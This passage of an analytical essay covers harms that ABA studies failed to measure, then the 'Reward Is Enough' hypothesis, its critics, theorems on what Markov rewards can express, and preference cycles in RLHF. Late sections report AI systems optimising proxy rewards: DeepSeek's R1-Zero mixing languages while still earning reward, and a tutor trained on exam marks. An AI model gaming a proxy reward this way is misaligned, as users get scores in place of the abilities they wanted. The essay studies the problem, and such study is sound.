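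The most recent defenders of ABA argue from evidence. Travers and Tincani (2025), in *In Defense of Applied Behavior Analysis and Evidence-Based Practice*, say that charges of coercion and trauma rest on myths, and that more than 50 years of research show that ABA supports autonomy and wellbeing. This is the right kind of defence, because better studies could confirm or refute it. For now it is limited, because the existing studies of ABA seldom recorded whether it caused harm.

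Consent is difficult because most of the children are very young and their parents decide for them. Wilkenfeld and McCarthy doubt that the parents always choose freely, since schools may press for ABA and health insurance in some American states covers nothing else. Some behaviour analysts now also ask for the child's assent. *Ableism in Applied Behavior Analysis* advises therapists to treat signs such as refusal or disengagement as a withdrawal of assent, and to respond by changing the materials, timing or order of tasks. It makes exceptions for safety and long-term quality of life, and accepts that a child may lose some teaching time. Wilkenfeld and McCarthy argue that radical behaviourism can't accommodate the idea that a choice deserves respect apart from its effects on wellbeing. If so, behaviour analysts who respect a child's refusal do so for a reason that doesn't come from their theory.

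### Choosing what to check

The problem with this alternative is that nobody can measure everything. A child in therapy might become more anxious, less curious or worse at drawing, among countless other changes. Someone has to choose which changes to look for, and that takes some kind of theory, even if it is only a hunch about what tends to go wrong.

The theory doesn't have to be complete, and there can be more than one. Behaviour analysts would check whether a skill lasts after the rewards stop and appears with new people. An economist would look at the subjects and activities that earn no reward. Psychologists who study motivation would watch what the child does in free time, and someone like the Brelands would ask what the species does when it expects food. Autistic adults have suggested looking for the strain of hiding natural behaviour, a check that no theory of reinforcement had included.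 These theories contradict one another in places, but people who disagree about why a child might lose interest in drawing can still agree to check whether it has happened.

Researchers can also ask a parent, a teacher or an older child what has changed since the training began, for better or worse, without naming an effect in advance. The answers will be unreliable evidence of cause, but they can reveal changes to measure properly in the next trial.

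Even a careful study can miss a rare harm. If a method does lasting harm to one child in 100, a study of 100 children has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of including none of the children it harms. With 300 children, the chance is still about 5%. If a study finds no sign of a particular harm, that harm is therefore probably not common, but the study provides no evidence about harms that nobody looked for.

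How much checking is enough depends on what is at stake. A teacher who hands out stickers for a week can reasonably watch what happens, because the children can go back to how they were. A programme that takes up most of a young child's waking week for two years needs much more evidence, because the child cannot get those years back. Doing nothing also carries risks, most clearly for a child in immediate danger, and a therapist may have to act before the research exists. She can then tell the parents which effects nobody has checked for and keep watching for them.

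## Whether reward is enough for intelligence, and what that would justify

*Reward Is Enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton of the AI company DeepMind, presents a modern relative of Skinner's theory. It hypothesises that intelligence and the abilities that go with it can be explained as ways of maximising reward. Its list of these abilities, quoted in the textbook's *Chapter 13 Reinforcement Learning*, includes perception, language, social intelligence, generalisation and imitation. Anyone who accepts the hypothesis might worry less about abilities that a reward doesn't measure, since a system good enough at maximising reward would seem bound to acquire them.

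### How one reward could call for many abilities

TechTalks' *DeepMind scientists* (2021) explains the idea with a squirrel whose reward is being less hungry. The squirrel needs good senses and nimble paws to find and collect nuts. Nuts run out in winter, so it has to store some and remember where they are. Other animals steal, so it needs enough social skill to protect its store. None of these abilities needs a separate reward, because a squirrel without them goes hungry.

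The reward can be very simple. Silver and his co-authors imagined an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects (quoted in Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021, *Scalar reward is not enough*). To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, or build a company.

A reward can also come very late. A chess program receives no reward until the game ends, and that one reward seems too little to teach it whether its twelfth move was good. Sutton explained the usual solution in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), a conversation with the psychologist Stephen Hanson. The program learns a value function, which predicts the final result from the current position. If a move raises the prediction, the program can learn from the change immediately.

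Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, turned these ideas into a research programme. They argue that AI systems have nearly used up the human data worth imitating and must now learn from the results of their own actions. AlphaProof, one of their examples, started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by working with a formal proving system. Silver and Sutton also want rewards to come from events in the world rather than from people judging in advance what will work. If a user asks to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. They repeat the argument that even one such reward "may be sufficient to induce broadly capable intelligence".

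### What would follow if the hypothesis were true

It is easy to slide between three claims here:

- Some reward, in some environment, would produce every ability that we associate with intelligence.
- This particular reward, in this environment, will produce the ability we want.
- An ability that the reward doesn't need will survive the training.

*Reward Is Enough* argues that some reward in some environment is enough for intelligence. A developer about to train a particular model needs the other two claims, and neither follows from this one.

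Suppose someone puts a bowl of nuts in the squirrel's garden every morning, all year round. The reward is still less hunger, but the squirrel can now get it without storing nuts or remembering where they are. Even a demanding environment may not be enough, because the learner must first find the rewarded behaviour. Silver and his co-authors offered no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. In Qu's experiment, models had to combine two operations to earn the reward, and those that never did so by chance learned nothing from it.

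Now suppose the squirrel with the bowl already has an excellent memory. It eats equally well whether it keeps this memory or loses it, so the reward gives us no reason to expect one outcome over the other. If remembering uses energy, a forgetful squirrel gets slightly less hungry, so maximising the reward favours forgetting.

The 2021 paper's argument covers only abilities that are "repeatedly demanded" by the environment. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton says that "All learning is continual", and he and Silver want agents to keep learning for years. Learning could change an ability that nothing demands throughout that time, whereas a developer can stop today's training and test the result. Such an ability may still survive, as variety did in the Iowa pigeons that kept using all 120 sequences, but the hypothesis does not imply that it will.

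If the hypothesis is true, it justifies some optimism about using reward to build abilities that the training requires, but it is no reason to skip testing other abilities.

### Roitblat's comparison with Skinner

The data scientist Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), objected that the hypothesis is circular. He argued that it defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measures success by reward, and then explains intelligence by the pursuit of reward. He compared this reasoning to that of a character in Molière who says opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

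Sutton came close to accepting this a few months later, when he told AIhub that anything with a general ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition", and that reward is enough for the problem but not for the solution. This position is defensible, because a clear statement of a problem can be very useful. But it lacks most of what a developer would want from the hypothesis, because someone can state a problem without knowing which training will solve it.

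Roitblat also thought the paper assumed after the fact that some reward must lie behind any behaviour, a mistake Chomsky had found in Skinner. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, similarly argues that the hypothesis overlaps substantially with radical behaviourism. Sutton, who came to AI from the study of animal learning, replied that he is not a behaviourist because his field studies what goes on inside the learner. He admitted that he hadn't looked closely at the old controversy, and his reply doesn't address the complaint that rewards are assumed after the fact.

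The complaint is easier to answer for machines, because a programmer writes down the reward before training starts and anyone can check whether the machine's behaviour increases it. It still applies to animals, because a theorist can choose among so many possible rewards that almost any habit will fit one of them. For a squirrel, as Vamplew and colleagues note, the 2021 paper suggests survival time, reproductive success or less pain.

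Roitblat also objects that reward only selects among things a learner already does, so it doesn't explain where new responses come from. A mouse in a cave won't learn to fly like a bat, however useful flying would be. He thinks psychologists were lucky in their choice of task, because pigeons tend to peck a lit key in a dark box even without a reward. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero also had more than reward to work with, because its designers gave it the rules, the possible moves and a method of searching ahead.

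But a small set of actions can be combined in a vast number of ways. AlphaZero's designers supplied the moves of chess and Go, and the program still found strategies that changed how people play, according to Silver and Sutton. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can produce 10^500 different answers of 100 tokens, so almost any text of that length is possible in principle. The practical limit is that useful answers rarely come up. Roitblat is right that something has to make success common enough to reward, and in language models that is mostly pretraining.

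Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, replied to Roitblat that neural networks have always ended up doing what critics called conceptually impossible. That is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of failure. Progress in AI since 2021 has strengthened that reason, but it isn't evidence that reward alone was responsible for the progress.

### Whether one number can stand for several aims

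Vamplew and colleagues accept that a single reward could produce some abilities, such as learning and imitation. They object to forcing several aims into one number. Suppose a school is choosing among three timetables. One is worth 10 for maths and 0 for music, another is worth 0 and 10, and a balanced one is worth 4 for each. If the school scores them by

w × maths + (1 − w) × music,

with w between 0 and 1, the balanced timetable always scores 4, while the better of the other two scores at least 5. No weight makes the balanced timetable win, even if every parent would choose it.

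A different formula would solve this. If the school scored each timetable by its weaker subject, the balanced one would win 4 to 0. But a single number can't represent every priority. For example, a driver might refuse to give up any safety for any gain in speed, and no formula can represent that preference if safety and speed can both vary continuously.

The paper also argues that animals have many separate drives. Pain calls for an immediate response, hunger can wait, and food is worth more to a hungry animal. This last point is weaker than it looks, because a single reward can depend on how hungry the animal is. Sutton replied that people manage to trade unlike things against each other, such as home life and work. He told AIhub that he would keep the single number as his "null hypothesis" for as long as he could.

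A defender of the hypothesis could also point to evolution, which has only one measure of success, reproduction, but has produced animals with many drives. An artificial agent might likewise develop several internal rewards while pursuing a single reward. Vamplew and colleagues answer that the agent would have to modify its own structure to do this, and that designing several rewards from the start is more practical. That is a sensible engineering argument, but it does not show that a single reward is insufficient in principle.

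Separate rewards have a practical advantage for capacities that are currently given little weight. An agent that tracks separate rewards for maths and music can keep learning about music while only maths is a priority, then adapt quickly if priorities change. This helps only with capacities that someone has thought to reward separately.

*Reward Is Not Enough*, an essay on an online forum, gives an example of how even one simple aim can be hard to reward. Suppose a young bird is learning to sing and gets more reward the better its song sounds. The bird also has to divide its time between practising and foraging. The reward encourages a good singer to practise when it should be eating, and gives a poor singer, which needs practice most, the least reason to practise. The bird could learn both how to sing and when to practise if each had its own reward.

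### A task that no standard reward can express

The reward hypothesis is the older assumption that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number over time. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* for the standard kind of reward. A Markov reward depends on the current situation and action, and sometimes on the next situation, but not on anything earlier.

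They proved that no Markov reward can express certain tasks, some of them very simple. In one of their examples, a pupil has a morning lesson and an afternoon lesson, and chooses maths or music for each. We want the pupil to do one of each, in either order. Let a and b be the rewards for maths and music in the morning, and c and d the rewards for maths and music in the afternoon.

| Morning | Afternoon | Total reward | Acceptable? |
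|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Music | a + d | Yes |
| Music | Maths | b + c | Yes |
| Maths | Maths | a + c | No |
| Music | Music | b + d | No |

The totals for the two acceptable days add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the totals for the two unacceptable days. The acceptable days therefore can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones, whatever the four numbers are.

The problem disappears if the afternoon's reward can depend on what the pupil did in the morning. In Page and Neuringer's lag schedules, a pigeon's food likewise depended on its recent sequences. So the theorem shows only that reward has to take account of the relevant history to train variety.

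A similar limit applies to a language model that is rewarded for each answer separately. If it sometimes gives answer A and sometimes answer B, its average reward lies between the rewards for the two, so mixing them never yields a higher average than always giving the better-rewarded answer.

Abel and colleagues also found an efficient way to construct a suitable reward when one exists, at least in environments with a finite number of situations. They generated random tasks in tiny environments, usually with four situations and three actions. In nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the tasks had no suitable reward, so the problem isn't confined to contrived cases. They proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which environment the learner will be in may therefore be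 unable to write a reward that works.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) studies other kinds of task that can be difficult to express with Markovian rewards, including "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. For example, we might want a robot always to be able to return to its starting point, whether or not it ever does. Unmeasured capacities also concern what a learner could do, which is one reason a reward for what it actually does can miss them.

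Michael Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when a Markov reward can express a goal, in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022). As *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) summarises the result, a person's preferences among ways of behaving must meet five conditions. Four are the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed for rational choice under uncertainty. Roughly, they are:

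- The person can compare any two prospects.
- The person's preferences never go round in a circle.
- If one prospect lies between two others in value, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as it.
- A preference between two prospects stays the same if each comes with the same chance of some third outcome.

The driver who won't trade any safety for speed breaks the condition about gambles.

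The fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, concerns delay. The discount factor γ is how much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now. If γ is 0.5 for a day's wait, the person must be indifferent between these two gambles:

- a two-thirds chance of cake tomorrow and a one-third chance of ice cream today
- a two-thirds chance of ice cream tomorrow and a one-third chance of cake today

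Waiting a day halves the value of each treat, so either gamble is worth a third of the cake plus a third of the ice cream. The condition also implies that the past can't change which of two futures the person prefers. The lesson task violates this condition, because after maths in the morning we want music in the afternoon, and after music we want maths.

A group's preferences can be circular even when no member's are. This matters for RLHF, in which a reward model learns from many people's preferences. Suppose three people rank answers A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward model can match all three majorities, because it would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses a similar three-answer example and shows that the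 problem can remain even if the model perfectly distinguishes the answers.

### What developers offer as justification

The Chinese company DeepSeek made a claim close to the reward-is-enough hypothesis in its 2025 report on R1. It wrote that if developers give a model the right incentives, "it autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies". Silver and Sutton quote this with approval. DeepSeek's evidence was that R1-Zero, an early version trained by reward without any supervised fine-tuning first, improved from 15.6% to over 70% accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition.

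The same report describes side effects. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, neither of which stopped it from earning rewards for correct answers. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, even though this slightly lowered performance. Later training for safety made R1 decline some factual questions, which lowered its score on a Chinese test of knowledge. DeepSeek also listed tasks at which R1 was worse than its earlier model V3, such as calling software functions and holding longer conversations. R1 started from V3's base model, not the finished V3, so these gaps don't necessarily mean that training removed abilities it once had.

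DeepSeek's justification in practice was therefore a good record on chosen tests and repairs for faults its researchers had noticed. This doesn't depend on a complete theory of behaviour, but it works better for some faults than for others. Anyone who reads a few answers will notice if one switches language partway through, but a fall in the variety of correct methods is much easier to miss because each answer looks fine by itself.

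Silver and Sutton propose making such repairs part of training. Users would report how satisfied they are, and their feedback would adjust the reward while the agent was still learning. People could then correct a harmful reward before it did too much damage, although Silver and Sutton acknowledge that this can't guarantee perfect alignment.

This kind of correction also depends on users noticing the problem. Silver and Sutton suggest exam results as the reward for an assistant that teaches Spanish. Judging by the teachers' prizes in Kenya, this reward may improve little except marks on those exams. A student might be delighted with her marks all year and tell the assistant so whenever it asked, then discover on a trip to Madrid that she couldn't follow a conversation.
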